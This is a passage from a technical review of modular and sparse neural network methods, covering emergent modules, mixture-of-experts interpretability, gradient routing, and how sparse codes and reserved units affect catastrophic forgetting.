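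Gradient descent can weaken long connections, but it can't easily move two units closer together. So about every 200 steps, the method checks the units with the largest total weights and swaps the positions of two units in a layer if this shortens the connections. Each unit keeps its weights, so the swap doesn't change the network's output.

In small networks, the results are simple enough to read from a drawing of the connections:

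- One network learned y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two parallel parts, each with only the inputs that its own formula uses.
- Another learned the three outputs x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One layer kept three active units, which computed the three squares for all the outputs to share.
- A third learned the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). In one layer only a single unit remained active, and it tracked the sum under the root.

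In these tasks, structure matched function because the formulas have clear parts and the penalty removed nearly every unnecessary connection. Béna and Goodman's modules could keep dozens of spare connections without penalty.

A network that learned addition modulo 59 is harder to interpret. It formed three modules, and removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but the large drops suggest that each module supplies only part of the evidence. If each could find the answer by itself, the other two should still get it right. Small changes in the initial weights led to different layouts, though usually with an odd number of modules.

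Making the structure clearer reduced accuracy somewhat. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and on the distance formula the loss rose about elevenfold, although it remained small. Liu and colleagues tested only small problems, where a person can inspect the whole network by eye, and left open whether the method works at larger scales.

### Sparse Competitive Modules

In August 2026, Rossigneux and Haroun proposed Sparse Competitive Modules, a method that controls which units are active without constraining the weights. It divides a layer into groups of units, or modules, and keeps only the module with the highest activation energy active for each input. A module's activation energy is the length of its activation vector. For example, if four modules of two units have activations (3, 4), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), their energies are 5, 1, 2 and 0, so the network keeps the first module's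 activations and sets the others to zero. This top-1 routing applies during both training and inference.

The method also converts the energies into proportions that add up to one, with the same exponential formula that a mixture of experts uses. In the example, they are 0.93, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, after rounding. Two terms in the loss act on these proportions:

- The sharpness term is the entropy of the proportions for one input, averaged over a batch. It is low when each input clearly favours one module.
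- The balance term is minus the entropy of the average proportions over the batch. It is low when the batch as a whole uses all the modules equally.

The network needs both, as the extreme cases for four modules show (in bits, where lower is better):

| How the inputs use the modules | Sharpness | Balance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input favours all four equally | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Every input chooses module 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
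| Each input chooses one, and all four are equally popular | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Without the balance term, one module could be selected for every input, through the same feedback that creates dead units under top-k. Neither routing term uses class labels, which enter only through the ordinary classification loss. In the divided layer, the gradient of that loss reaches only the selected module. Many ways of dividing the images among modules would satisfy the routing terms equally well, and the classification loss favours those that help distinguish the classes.

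Rossigneux and Haroun trained a small convolutional network with three fully connected hidden layers of 512 units on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. In the main experiment they divided the middle one into four modules:

| Training | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Class–module information, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 47.8% | 0.05 bits |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 49.0% | 0.07 bits |
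| Sparse Competitive Modules | 57.8% | 48.9% | 0.94 bits |

The method lowered accuracy by about 1 point on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100 the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. An information value of 0.94 bits is roughly what would result if just under 80% of each class's images went to one module. The 18-fold increase over ordinary training that Rossigneux and Haroun report means little because the ordinary value is so close to zero. With 50 test images per class, chance imbalances would make even random selection appear to give about 0.04 bits.

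In these experiments the modules had soft borders. Each unit belonged partly to several modules arranged in a ring, and the modules competed for a fixed total width. This arrangement raised the information from 0.59 to 0.92 bits in a comparison with four modules and hardly affected accuracy, but it also made neighbouring modules share some units.

Classes from the same broad ImageNet group had the same main module about three times as often as expected by chance. If classes were spread evenly across four modules, two random classes would share a main module about 24% of the time, so three times that rate would be nearly three quarters of related pairs. Networks with more modules tended to subdivide the same groups. Of the pairs of classes that shared a main module in a four-module network, 28% also shared one in a separately trained eight-module network, compared with 14% by chance. If the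 eight-module network had split each of the four modules' classes exactly in half, the figure would have been about 48%.

To test whether the top-1 rule matters during training, Rossigneux and Haroun trained a control network with the same routing terms but with all the modules active. Its energies also came to depend on the class, but it performed poorly when they restricted it to one module per input, because each module had learned to rely on the others. A module can therefore be specialised in how it is used and still be unable to work alone. Switching on all the modules in the sparsely trained network did less harm, lowering its accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5% in one run.

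They also tested function by removing one module at a time. In the middle layer, this lowered accuracy by 22 points on the classes that favoured the module and by 11 points on the others, a gap of 11 points. In the ordinary network, removing the strongest block of units for each class gave a gap of 10 points (32 against 22). In the last hidden layer, the gap was 18 points with the new method and 7 without it. So in the middle layer, the method greatly changed how inputs used the modules but made little difference to this measure of function. The comparison is based on a single run.

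In ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, Rossigneux and Haroun obtained higher information values, about 1.5 to 1.6 bits, with accuracy within 1 point of the baseline. They divided at most three layers in any network, so the method has not yet produced modules that span a whole network.

### What experts specialise in

A mixture of experts also sends each input to a few modules, but it chooses them with a separate learned router rather than by the modules' own energies. Its training needs a similar balance term, because otherwise a few experts tend to receive most of the tokens. In Rossigneux and Haroun's comparison, a learned router matched their method with four modules, but with 16 it reached only 51.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for their method. They tested a small image classifier, however, and designers of large language models use learned routers successfully.

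Text contains many more narrow topics and grammatical patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert has to cover several. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) therefore argues that experts, despite their name, mostly do not specialise in a subject such as medicine or mathematics. The topics an expert covers may be related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, or unrelated. The paper calls the unrelated case superposed specialisation, by analogy with units that respond to several unrelated features.

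They give two reasons to expect it. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. And if a training batch covers few subjects, the balance term forces the router to spread each subject over many experts. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the two models they studied, because its batches contain 4 million tokens and should cover many subjects, unless training balances the experts over smaller portions of each batch.

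To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whereas 20 random features would fall into about 16.6.

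Experts are therefore more coherent than a random collection but cover much more than one narrow topic. The result doesn't quite rule out that each expert covers one broad subject, because with 50 groups a subject as large as medicine might occupy several. The descriptions of individual experts are stronger evidence against this, since one expert handled C preprocessor directives as well as herbs and spices, and another handled both medical conditions and electronic components.

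The paper's method, RouterInterp, turns such features into a description of an expert. It selects 45 features per expert and collects passages in which a feature is active, including some where the router chose the expert and some where it did not. A language model compares the two groups and writes a description, which another model uses to predict whether the expert was active in new passages. Lasy and colleagues score the predictions with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that are found. Always predicting that the expert was active would score 0.26.

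| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert has most effect | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp does best, but in a typical setting on gpt-oss-20b, more than half of its positive predictions were wrong. Much of what determines the routing is therefore still unexplained.

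Lasy and colleagues discuss three other studies, all from 2026, that seem to have found experts with clear specialities. Lasby and colleagues removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code. Bandarkar and colleagues found experts that prefer particular languages, and Fayyaz and colleagues could switch a model's safety refusals on and off through a small set of experts. Lasy and colleagues reply that these studies show that an expert takes part in a task, not that it does nothing else. An expert that often processes Spanish may process other inputs most of the time. The inverted mask tests for this kind of exclusive function. A comparable test for experts would be to remove the Spanish ones and measure the damage to everything except Spanish.

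More experts might make each one narrower. Park and colleagues (2024) designed Monet, a model with a very large number of experts, and Lasy and colleagues report that its routing becomes easier to interpret as the number grows. They also note that ordinary models can already combine their experts in a huge number of ways, and that these combinations may be more specific than any single expert.

### Modules assigned by the designer

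In all these methods, someone has to find out after training what each module does. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the designer decides before training which data should train which part of the network, and masks the gradient accordingly. For example, the designer might reserve units 3 and 4 of a four-unit layer for chemistry. The mask (0, 0, 1, 1) then lets only those two units learn from chemistry text, and (1, 1, 0, 0) lets only the other two learn from other text.

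Top-1 routing in Sparse Competitive Modules also limits the classification gradient to one module, but it selects that module by the activations, whereas gradient routing selects it by the data's label. Selecting by label lets a user remove an ability selectively, as Golechha and colleagues note. Deleting units 3 and 4 should remove the network's ability in chemistry and leave the rest intact.

To assign modules, the designer has to know the relevant categories in advance and label the data. Emergent modules need no labels and may reveal divisions that nobody thought of, but they may also combine unrelated things, such as preprocessor directives and spices. An assigned module has a known purpose, but it may not contain everything the network has learned about its subject. If some chemistry text lacks a label, its gradient trains units 1 and 2, and some of what the network learned about chemistry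 remains when the user deletes the other two. The designer therefore still has to ablate the module and test the network on chemistry questions.

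## Does less overlap mean less forgetting?

Sparse codes and separate modules should both reduce forgetting by keeping new learning from altering the units or weights that store earlier learning. For sparse codes, a few lines of algebra make this argument precise and show its assumptions.

### How one training step changes other outputs

Suppose that an encoder turns each input x into a code φ(x), a list of activations, and that training never changes the encoder. A linear readout multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so the output is y = w·φ(x). If the target is t and the loss is ½(y − t)², a gradient step on x with learning rate α changes the weights by

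Δw = −α(y − t)φ(x).

The output for another input x′ then changes by

Δy′ = −α(y − t) φ(x)·φ(x′).

This equals minus the learning rate times the error times the inner product of the two codes (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). If no unit is active for both inputs, the inner product is zero, and training on x does not change the output for x′.

The output for x itself changes by the same formula, with φ(x)·φ(x) as the last factor. The share of the correction that spills over to x′ is therefore φ(x)·φ(x′) divided by φ(x)·φ(x). For on/off units, this is the fraction of x's active units that are also active for x′. Random codes with 10 of 1,000 units active share 0.1 units on average, so on average 1% of a correction spills over, and about 90% of pairs share no units. With 100 units active, two codes share 10 units on average, and 10% of a correction spills over.

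Small shifts can add up if the errors are in the same direction. In class-incremental learning, for example, training on new classes keeps lowering the scores of old classes that no longer appear. With equal errors, one step on each of 100 new inputs would shift an old output by about one full correction with the sparser code and about ten with the denser one.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

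- The encoder stays fixed while the readout learns.
- Inputs that need different outputs have codes with little overlap. This is true of random sparse codes but not necessarily of codes for real images.
- The readout has no bias. A bias acts like a unit that is active for every input, so it adds 1 to every inner product.
- The optimiser changes each weight only in proportion to its current gradient.

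Each assumption fails in at least one of the networks described below.

### Activation sharpening

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, proposed that catastrophic forgetting results directly from overlap between representations. He measured overlap by taking the smaller of the two activations for each unit and averaging these values over the layer. For the codes (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

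To reduce overlap, he trained networks with a method he called activation sharpening. For each training example, it works as follows:

1. The network passes the input forward to the hidden layer and records the activations.
2. The method raises the activation A of each of the k most active units to A + α(1 − A), and lowers that of every other unit to A − αA. Here α is the sharpening factor.
3. It treats the difference between the old and new activations as an error, and adjusts the weights between the input and the hidden layer to reduce it.
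4. The network then processes the input again and learns from its output error in the usual way.

With k = 1 and α = 0.2, activations of (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1) become targets of (0.92, 0.56, 0.32, 0.08). Over many repetitions, a few units become highly active and the rest become nearly inactive. Unlike top-k, the method doesn't directly set any unit to zero, so the network needs no special rule after training.

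French tested this on a small network with eight inputs, eight hidden units and eight outputs. It learned eleven associations and then one new one. He then counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven, averaged over 20 runs:

| Units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

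Networks whose codes overlapped less generally relearned the old association faster. But when French first tested them on it, before relearning, at least one output unit was almost completely wrong in nearly every case. The experiment therefore shows that sharpening made lost associations easier to recover, not that the network kept them. French also stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the average relearning times for the slower networks may be too low.

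He suggested choosing the smallest k that gives more codes than inputs to learn. With eight units and twelve associations, the rule sets k = 2, which also gave the fastest relearning.

### What sharpening costs

French expected sharpening to impair generalisation because it forces the input through a bottleneck that loses some information. He thought a trade-off between forgetting and generalisation was inevitable, but had not yet measured it.

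Later evidence was mixed. French's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* summarises a workshop where the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky reported that sharpening could greatly reduce interference without harming generalisation. Generalisation suffered in models whose hidden units responded to fixed, non-overlapping ranges of inputs. Lewandowsky also reduced interference without sparse codes, by changing the network's inputs from 0s and 1s to −1s and +1s. This change, like the subtracting rule that Rolls and Treves analysed, can stop overlapping patterns from interfering with each other.

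French (1994) replied in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations* that Lewandowsky's group had shown only that the overall level of output activity stayed the same, and that the pattern of outputs could still change a great deal. In his example, a network with three hidden units and five outputs learns to turn on output 1, 3 or 5. If each input activates exactly one hidden unit, outputs 2 and 4 stay off for every input, so the network can distinguish new inputs by only three of its outputs. The example shows a loss of variety in the outputs, but not that the variety would have been useful, since no training example used outputs 2 and 4.

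### Sparse codes that share the same few units

French then found a case in which sharpening made forgetting worse. He trained a network with ten hidden units to name the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. The network then learned ten invented "mavericks", who voted like Democrats on six key issues but called themselves Republicans, or the reverse, and it completely forgot the original 50. Networks with very sparse codes took longer than an ordinary network to relearn the original members. Sharpening four units spread activity more widely and brought the relearning time back to the ordinary level.

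The average overlap between the codes for Democrats and Republicans was low, but only because most units were inactive for both. The two parties largely shared the few active units. Training on the mavericks changed those units' weights, which disturbed what the network had learned about both parties, and few other active units could compensate.

French's overlap measure can miss this. Suppose two inputs both have the code (0.9, 0.9, 0, …, 0) in a layer of ten units. Because the codes are identical, 100% of any correction to one spills over to the other, yet their overlap is only 0.18. Now suppose one input sets the first five units to 0.8 and the other five to 0.2, and a second input does the reverse. Their overlap is slightly higher, at 0.2, but only 47% of a correction to one spills over to the other. The share of a correction that spills over is therefore a better guide than overlap averaged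 over the layer.

French's solution was context biasing, which separates the codes of inputs with different targets without making them sparse. The network remembers the target and the hidden code of the previous example. It computes a, the fraction of target bits that differ between the previous example and the new one, and adjusts each hidden activation A of the new example:

- If A is at least as high as the unit's previous activation, it becomes A + aβ(1 − A).
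- If A is lower, it becomes (1 − aβ)A.

The coefficient β controls the strength of the adjustment. As in sharpening, the network then changes its incoming weights to bring its activations closer to the adjusted values. Suppose the previous code was (0.8, 0.3), the new one is (0.6, 0.5), the targets are opposite (a = 1) and β is 0.2. The new code becomes (0.48, 0.6), which is further from the previous code in both units. If the targets are the same, a is zero and the code stays the same.

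On the voting data, context biasing cut relearning time by more than half compared with ordinary training. The codes for the two parties were well separated and used the whole hidden layer. But French had chosen this dataset because sparse codes failed on it, and the network had one output, so it had only two groups to keep apart. Context biasing might do less well with many classes, because it compares each example only with the one before it.

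### When the encoder also learns

In an ordinary network, training changes the hidden units' incoming weights as well as the readout, so the codes themselves move. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, work out how this affects interference. Their network has one hidden layer with incoming weights V, biases b, outgoing weights u and an activation function σ. If z and z′ are the hidden units' summed inputs for x and x′, then to a first approximation the following expression replaces the inner product of the codes:

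σ(z)·σ(z′) + (x·x′ + 1) Σ uⱼ² σ′(zⱼ) σ′(z′ⱼ).

Here σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The first term comes from changes to the outgoing weights and is the inner product from before. The second comes from changes to the incoming weights and biases. (Lan and colleagues put the sum of the squared outgoing weights in front of the second term, but each unit's weight belongs inside the sum. The correction does not affect their argument.)

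Sparse codes can make the first term zero while the second stays nonzero. For instance, a unit that uses the S-shaped function tanh might have a summed input of 0 on one example and 1 on another. Its activation on the first example is 0, but its slope is 1 on the first and 0.42 on the second. The unit adds nothing to the inner product of the codes, but training on the first example still changes its response to the second.

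With ReLU, an inactive unit also has a slope of zero, so both terms vanish if two inputs share no active units, but this protection may not last. For example, a unit with incoming weights (1, −1) has a summed input of 0.5 for the input (1, 0.5) and −0.5 for (0.5, 1), so only the first activates it. If training on the first input adds c times that input to the weights, the summed input for the second becomes −0.5 + c. Once c exceeds 0.5, both inputs activate the unit, and later training steps on one will affect the other.

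Lan and colleagues propose an activation function whose output and slope are both near zero for most inputs:

Elephant(z) = h / (1 + |z/a|^d).

The elephant function is a bell-shaped curve of height h. Its width depends on a, and the steepness of its sides depends on d. With h = 1, a = 1 and d = 8, the output is 0.996 at z = 0.5, 0.5 at z = 1 and 0.004 at z = 2. Unlike a ReLU unit, which responds to everything above its threshold, an elephant unit responds only within a narrow band, and its slope is large only near the edges of that band.

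Lan and colleagues prove that interference is exactly zero in the limit of very large d if, for every hidden unit, the summed inputs for x and x′ differ by more than 2a. The band is 2a wide, so no unit can then be active for both inputs. This condition is demanding because it must hold for every unit in the layer. In the same limit, the bell becomes a box with a slope of zero everywhere except at its edges, so the incoming weights almost stop learning and the encoder is again partly fixed. In practice, they used values of d such as 4 and 8.

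In their simplest experiment, they trained networks with 1,000 hidden units to reproduce a sine wave from 200 points, shown once each, from left to right. The elephant network's error was about 100 times lower than that of networks with ReLU, tanh and two other standard activation functions. A network trained to have sparse codes did only slightly better than the standard ones. In a second test, they changed the target value at one point of a sine wave the networks had already learned. Both a ReLU network and an elephant network learned the new value, but the ReLU network's outputs changed across the whole curve, while the elephant network's changed mainly near that point.

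Lan and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Its training targets shift as it improves, so it can forget even while learning a single task. Many systems reduce this forgetting with a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they keep training on. In four small games and control tasks, the researchers cut the buffer from 10,000 entries to as few as 32. The elephant networks still performed well, while networks with other functions, including three designed to produce sparse codes, performed much worse.

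Elephant networks also scored higher on average in ten Atari games with a buffer of one million entries. This is weaker evidence about forgetting, because a buffer that large already limits forgetting and the function could help in other ways. The function's width, a, also needs tuning. Its best value was about 0.1 in one game and about 1.2 in another, and Lan and colleagues have no principled method for choosing it.

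### A trainable version of sparse distributed memory

Bricken and colleagues tested low overlap in a harder setting with a network based on Kanerva's sparse distributed memory. Its hidden units are Kanerva's storage locations, and gradient descent trains both their incoming and outgoing weights. After every training step, the method sets negative weights to zero and rescales each unit's incoming weights to length 1. It also rescales the inputs to length 1 and uses no biases, so a unit's activation depends only on how closely its incoming weights match the input's direction.

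If a is the list of activations, the layer's output is

a* = max(0, a − I),

where I is the (k+1)th largest activation. This is the subtractive form of top-k. The network also reduces k gradually over the first s epochs. At epoch E it is

k = max(k_target, ⌊k_max − E(k_max − k_target)/s⌋),

where k_max is the full number of units and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Bricken and colleagues took the idea from young neurons, which are excited at first by GABA, a chemical that later inhibits them. In a version closer to the biology, each unit has its own counter and switches from excitation to inhibition after it has been active often enough. The simpler schedule worked equally well as long as weights and inputs were never negative.

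Subtraction also reduces spillover. Suppose two inputs produce activations of (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.45). Plain top-2 gives the codes (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.9, 0), and 27% of a correction to the first spills over to the second. With subtraction, the codes are (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.05, 0.45, 0), and the spillover is about 4%. The inputs still share the second unit, but it is barely in the top two for the second input, so it contributes very little after subtraction. Bricken and colleagues offer another explanation, that subtraction slows learning where many units match an input almost equally well.

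### Results on Split CIFAR-10

The main test was Split CIFAR-10, which divides the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs that the network learns one after another. The test was class-incremental, so a network that remembers only the last pair scores about 20%. A convolutional network with frozen weights, already trained on ImageNet, converted each image into 256 numbers. Bricken and colleagues also trained the sparse network on ImageNet, then reset its outgoing weights and trained it on each pair for 2,000 epochs to encourage forgetting.

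The sparse network was compared with three methods that estimate how important each weight is for old tasks and penalise changes to the important ones: elastic weight consolidation (EWC), memory aware synapses (MAS) and synaptic intelligence. These methods need to know when one task ends and the next begins, and they at least double the memory needed for the weights. The sparse network needs neither the task boundaries nor the extra memory.

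Another competitor was a model of a learning circuit in the fruit fly's brain, which Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha published in 2021. According to Bricken and colleagues, it is also a form of sparse distributed memory. Its incoming weights are sparse and fixed and its hidden layer uses top-k, so it comes close to the case of a fixed encoder with a learned readout. The final accuracies, averaged over five random ways of pairing the classes, were:

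| Method | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | – | 21% |
| Plain top-k, k = 10 | 29% | – |
| Synaptic intelligence | 34% | 44% |
| EWC | 67% | 65% |
| MAS | 69% | 67% |
| Sparse-memory network, k = 10 | 63% | 71% |
| Sparse-memory network, k = 1 | 70% | – |
| Fly model | 70% | 82% |
| Sparse-memory network with EWC | 83% | 86% |
| All classes trained together | 93% | 93% |

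Sparse activation alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. With 1,000 units, plain top-k reached 29% accuracy and the sparse-memory network reached 63%, although both allowed at most ten active units per input. The sparse-memory network improved much more when Bricken and colleagues added EWC. EWC protects individual weights, while top-k limits which units learn from each input.

The fly model's high score with 10,000 units fits the argument for a fixed encoder, although the comparison is not entirely equal. The fly model was trained on each pair of classes for one epoch instead of 2,000, because Bricken and colleagues expected longer training to make it forget. It also benefited more from extra units, probably because fixed random weights need a large layer to produce codes that differ enough.

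EWC and MAS were strong competitors because Bricken and colleagues tuned them carefully. They raised EWC's accuracy on Split MNIST to 63%, from the 20% reported in an earlier study. The original network had produced output probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that almost no gradient remained for estimating the importance of its weights, so they made these probabilities less extreme during that estimate.

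The ranking varied on other data. When networks with 10,000 units learned 100 classes in 50 pairs, the fly model reached 58%, the sparse-memory network with EWC 51%, the sparse-memory network alone 43% and MAS 40%. On Split MNIST, without pretraining, the sparse-memory network with k = 10 reached 53%, while EWC reached 61% with 1,000 units and 67% with 10,000. The sparse-memory network reached 69% with k = 1 and 1,000 units.

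However, a smaller k is not always better. With 1,000 units and 100 classes, k = 10 gave 39% and k = 1 gave 32%. One active unit per input allows only 1,000 different sets of active units, and similar classes may share them. This resembles French's problem of having too few codes for the associations.

### Which parts of the network matter

Bricken and colleagues changed one part of the network at a time, using 1,000 units and k = 10 on Split CIFAR-10:

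| Change | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Allow negative weights | 57% |
| Use momentum | 54% |
| Keep the winners' activations unchanged | 38% |
| Use the final k from the start | 35% |
| Use the Adam optimiser | 23% |
| Use the RMSProp optimiser | 20% |
| Do not rescale weights and inputs to length 1 | 20% |
| Add biases to the hidden units | 20% |
| Add biases to the output units | 20% |

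Without rescaling, a few units can win for nearly every input because their weights are large. Take the input (0.6, 0.8) and two units with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 0). The first unit matches the input exactly and has an activation of 1, but the second wins with 1.8. If the second unit's weights are rescaled to (1, 0), its activation falls to 0.6 and the first unit wins. A large bias can have the same effect as large weights. Each new task then trains the same few units, overwriting what they learned from earlier tasks.

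Biases in the output layer cause forgetting more directly. Training on a new pair of classes raises their output biases, which favours them for every image. In the subtractive top-2 example, adding an output bias increases the spillover from about 4% to 76%, because it adds 1 to inner products that were only 0.34 and 0.015. Removing the output biases from the other networks made no difference, possibly because their codes already had large inner products.

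Bricken and colleagues also used entropy to measure how many classes activated each unit. Entropy is 0 if a unit responds to one class and about 2.3 if it responds equally to all ten. The average, weighted by how often each unit was active, was 0.99 in the sparse-memory network, 1.48 with plain top-k and 2.25 with ReLU. These networks, all trained with momentum, had accuracies of 54%, 29% and 21% respectively. Networks with less specialised units forgot more, and two further versions of the sparse network broadly fit this pattern. However, plain top-k left 55% of its units dead, so the networks differed in more than specialisation.

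### Stale momentum

Momentum breaks the assumption that a silent unit's weights stay the same. An optimiser with momentum updates each weight using a decaying sum of past gradients, not just the current one. With the usual decay factor of 0.9, a gradient of 1 produces an update of 1, followed by 0.9, 0.81 and so on. If the unit falls silent after the first update, its weights keep moving in the old direction, by a total of nine times that update. This effect, called stale momentum, is one cause of dead units.

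Some optimisers cause a second problem when the unit becomes active again. RMSProp divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so a steady gradient changes a weight by about the learning rate. If the unit is inactive for a long time, this average falls almost to zero. With a decay factor of 0.99, the first new gradient then changes the weight by about ten times the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. This can move the unit's weights so far from the data that it never wins again.

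When Bricken and colleagues trained the sparse network directly on image pixels, Adam and RMSProp kept killing units long after the units had begun competing. The researchers suspect that sudden jumps in a unit's weights do more harm than the updates it receives while inactive. On the preprocessed images, the two optimisers killed no units during pretraining but still led to severe forgetting later. Ordinary gradient descent without momentum avoids both problems, though its learning rate needs more careful tuning.

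A ReLU network trained with Adam on CIFAR-10 pixels lost up to 95% of its units with little effect on accuracy, so a standard accuracy test may not reveal the damage. A network that must keep learning needs those units for later tasks.

### The frozen encoder

All the Split CIFAR-10 scores in the tables depend on an image encoder that never learns the classes in sequence. The encoder was trained on ImageNet, which contains many images of animals and vehicles much like those in CIFAR-10. The scores therefore measure forgetting in the layers after the encoder, and are weak evidence of whether a whole image network would forget.

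Two further experiments separate the encoder from the pretraining of the sparse network:

- Without the encoder, a sparse-memory network with 10,000 units, pretrained on ImageNet pixels, reached 42% on Split CIFAR-10. Training on all classes together gave only 53%. The sparse network thus kept about the same share of the achievable accuracy as it did with the encoder (42/53 compared with 71/93).
- With the encoder but without ImageNet pretraining of the sparse network, 10,000 units reached 77%, which is higher than the 71% with pretraining. With 1,000 units and k = 1, accuracy fell from 70% to 56%.

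The encoder therefore raises the maximum accuracy, while pretraining the sparse layer helps mainly when there are few units. Hetherington had also reported a benefit from pretraining, at the workshop that French summarised. Networks that had first learned many items of the same kind gave new items codes that overlapped less, which nearly eliminated interference.

The sparse layer needs inputs that stay fixed, such as pixels or frozen encodings. The jointly trained convolutional network mentioned earlier, in which many units died, also failed at continual learning.

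Sparsity also lowers accuracy when forgetting is not an issue. In a network trained jointly on all of CIFAR-10, the sparse layer matched ReLU only when k was at least 250. On the small-image version of ImageNet, even k = 2,500 with 10,000 units reduced accuracy. Bricken and colleagues suggest making layers wider instead of reducing k. Protecting old memories may leave too little room for new ones. On Split MNIST, networks that combined the sparse memory with EWC did not fully learn the last pair of digits, even with longer training.

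### A direct test of sparse updates

Most of these comparisons change several properties at once. Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025), in *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, tried to vary only how much of a network each example updates. Their network, CobwebNN, is a tree of concepts, each of which stores a typical input and a set of class probabilities. In sparse mode, an example updates the concepts along one path through the tree. In dense mode, it updates every path in proportion to how well that path fits the example.

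Barari and colleagues tested both modes on digits, clothing, medical scans and CIFAR-10. One class appeared only in the first two of ten batches of data, and they tracked how well the network still recognised it after each batch. Accuracy on this class fell about equally in both modes. They write in the abstract that sparse updates help to reduce interference, but they call this experiment inconclusive.

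Sparse updates could reduce interference without the effect appearing in this test, for at least two reasons. If one path fits an example far better than the others, the dense mode updates little else, so the two modes are nearly the same. If old and new classes use the same path, updating only that path does not protect the old classes. To tell these possibilities apart, an experiment would have to measure both how many concepts each example updates and how much the updates for old and new classes overlap.

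Another of their experiments suggests that the learning rate also affects forgetting. They compared CobwebNN in sparse mode with Cobweb/4V, a related system that does not use gradient descent, and gave both a fixed tree. Cobweb/4V stores the average of all the examples a concept has received, so the 100th example moves the average only 1% of the way toward that example. Cobweb/4V retained the old class much better than CobwebNN, whose learning rate does not shrink as examples accumulate. In the formula for interference, a smaller learning rate reduces the change to old outputs even when codes overlap, but it also slows any learning that depends on the same weights. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the experiment does not show how much of the better retention comes from the shrinking learning rate.

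## Separate units or modules for separate tasks

A sparse code makes new learning less likely to change the weights that store old learning, but those weights can still change. A stricter approach is to reserve parameters for each task. The method finds the units that a task needs, freezes their weights, and trains the next task on the remaining units.

PackNet removes redundant weights after each task so that later tasks can use the space, according to *Distillation-Guided Structural Transfer for Continual Learning Beyond Sparse Distributed Memory* (Xue, Ran and colleagues, 2025). Piggyback keeps all of a pretrained network's weights fixed and learns a mask for each new task that selects which weights to use. Such methods typically need information about where one task ends and the next begins, as well as extra memory for the masks.

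### One network, two tasks

Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, reserve whole filters of a convolutional network. To decide which ones a task needs, they estimate each filter's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the network's performance when the filter is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the filters one at a time. Until a filter is added, it outputs only its average response.

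This measure gives credit to duplicate filters, which single-unit ablation makes look worthless. Whichever of two duplicates is added first raises the accuracy and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. The method may still waste space by reserving both, because their scores are equal.

Exact values are impractical to compute, since ten filters already form 1,024 subsets and a real network has thousands of filters. Even on a small dataset, an exact calculation was only 30% complete after a week on four GPUs. Vahedifar and colleagues instead sample random orders, skip the early part of each order, where the network barely works, and concentrate on the filters closest to the cutoff.

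For example, suppose that a network has ten units and each task may claim two:

1. The network learns to tell cats from dogs, and training adjusts all ten units. Units 3 and 7 turn out to have the highest Shapley values, so they form the mask for this task. The method freezes their incoming weights.
2. The network learns to tell cars from trucks. Each gradient step is now w ← w − η(g ⊙ m), where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient, and m is 0 for the weights of frozen units and 1 for all others. With η = 0.1, a gradient of 0.5 on a weight of unit 3 changes nothing, while a gradient of −0.2 on a weight of unit 4 raises that weight by 0.02. Units 3 and 7 still pass on their activations, so the new task can make use of them.
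3. Units 3 and 5 have the highest values for the second task and form its mask. The frozen set is now units 3, 5 and 7.

Frozen weights alone do not guarantee that the network still recognises cats. If unit 7 receives input from unit 4, which the second task has changed, unit 7 will respond differently even though its own weights are the same. The mask solves this problem when a tester says that a picture belongs to the first task. The network can then hold every unit except 3 and 7 at the average it had when that task ended, and use the output weights from that time, so that it computes exactly what it computed before.

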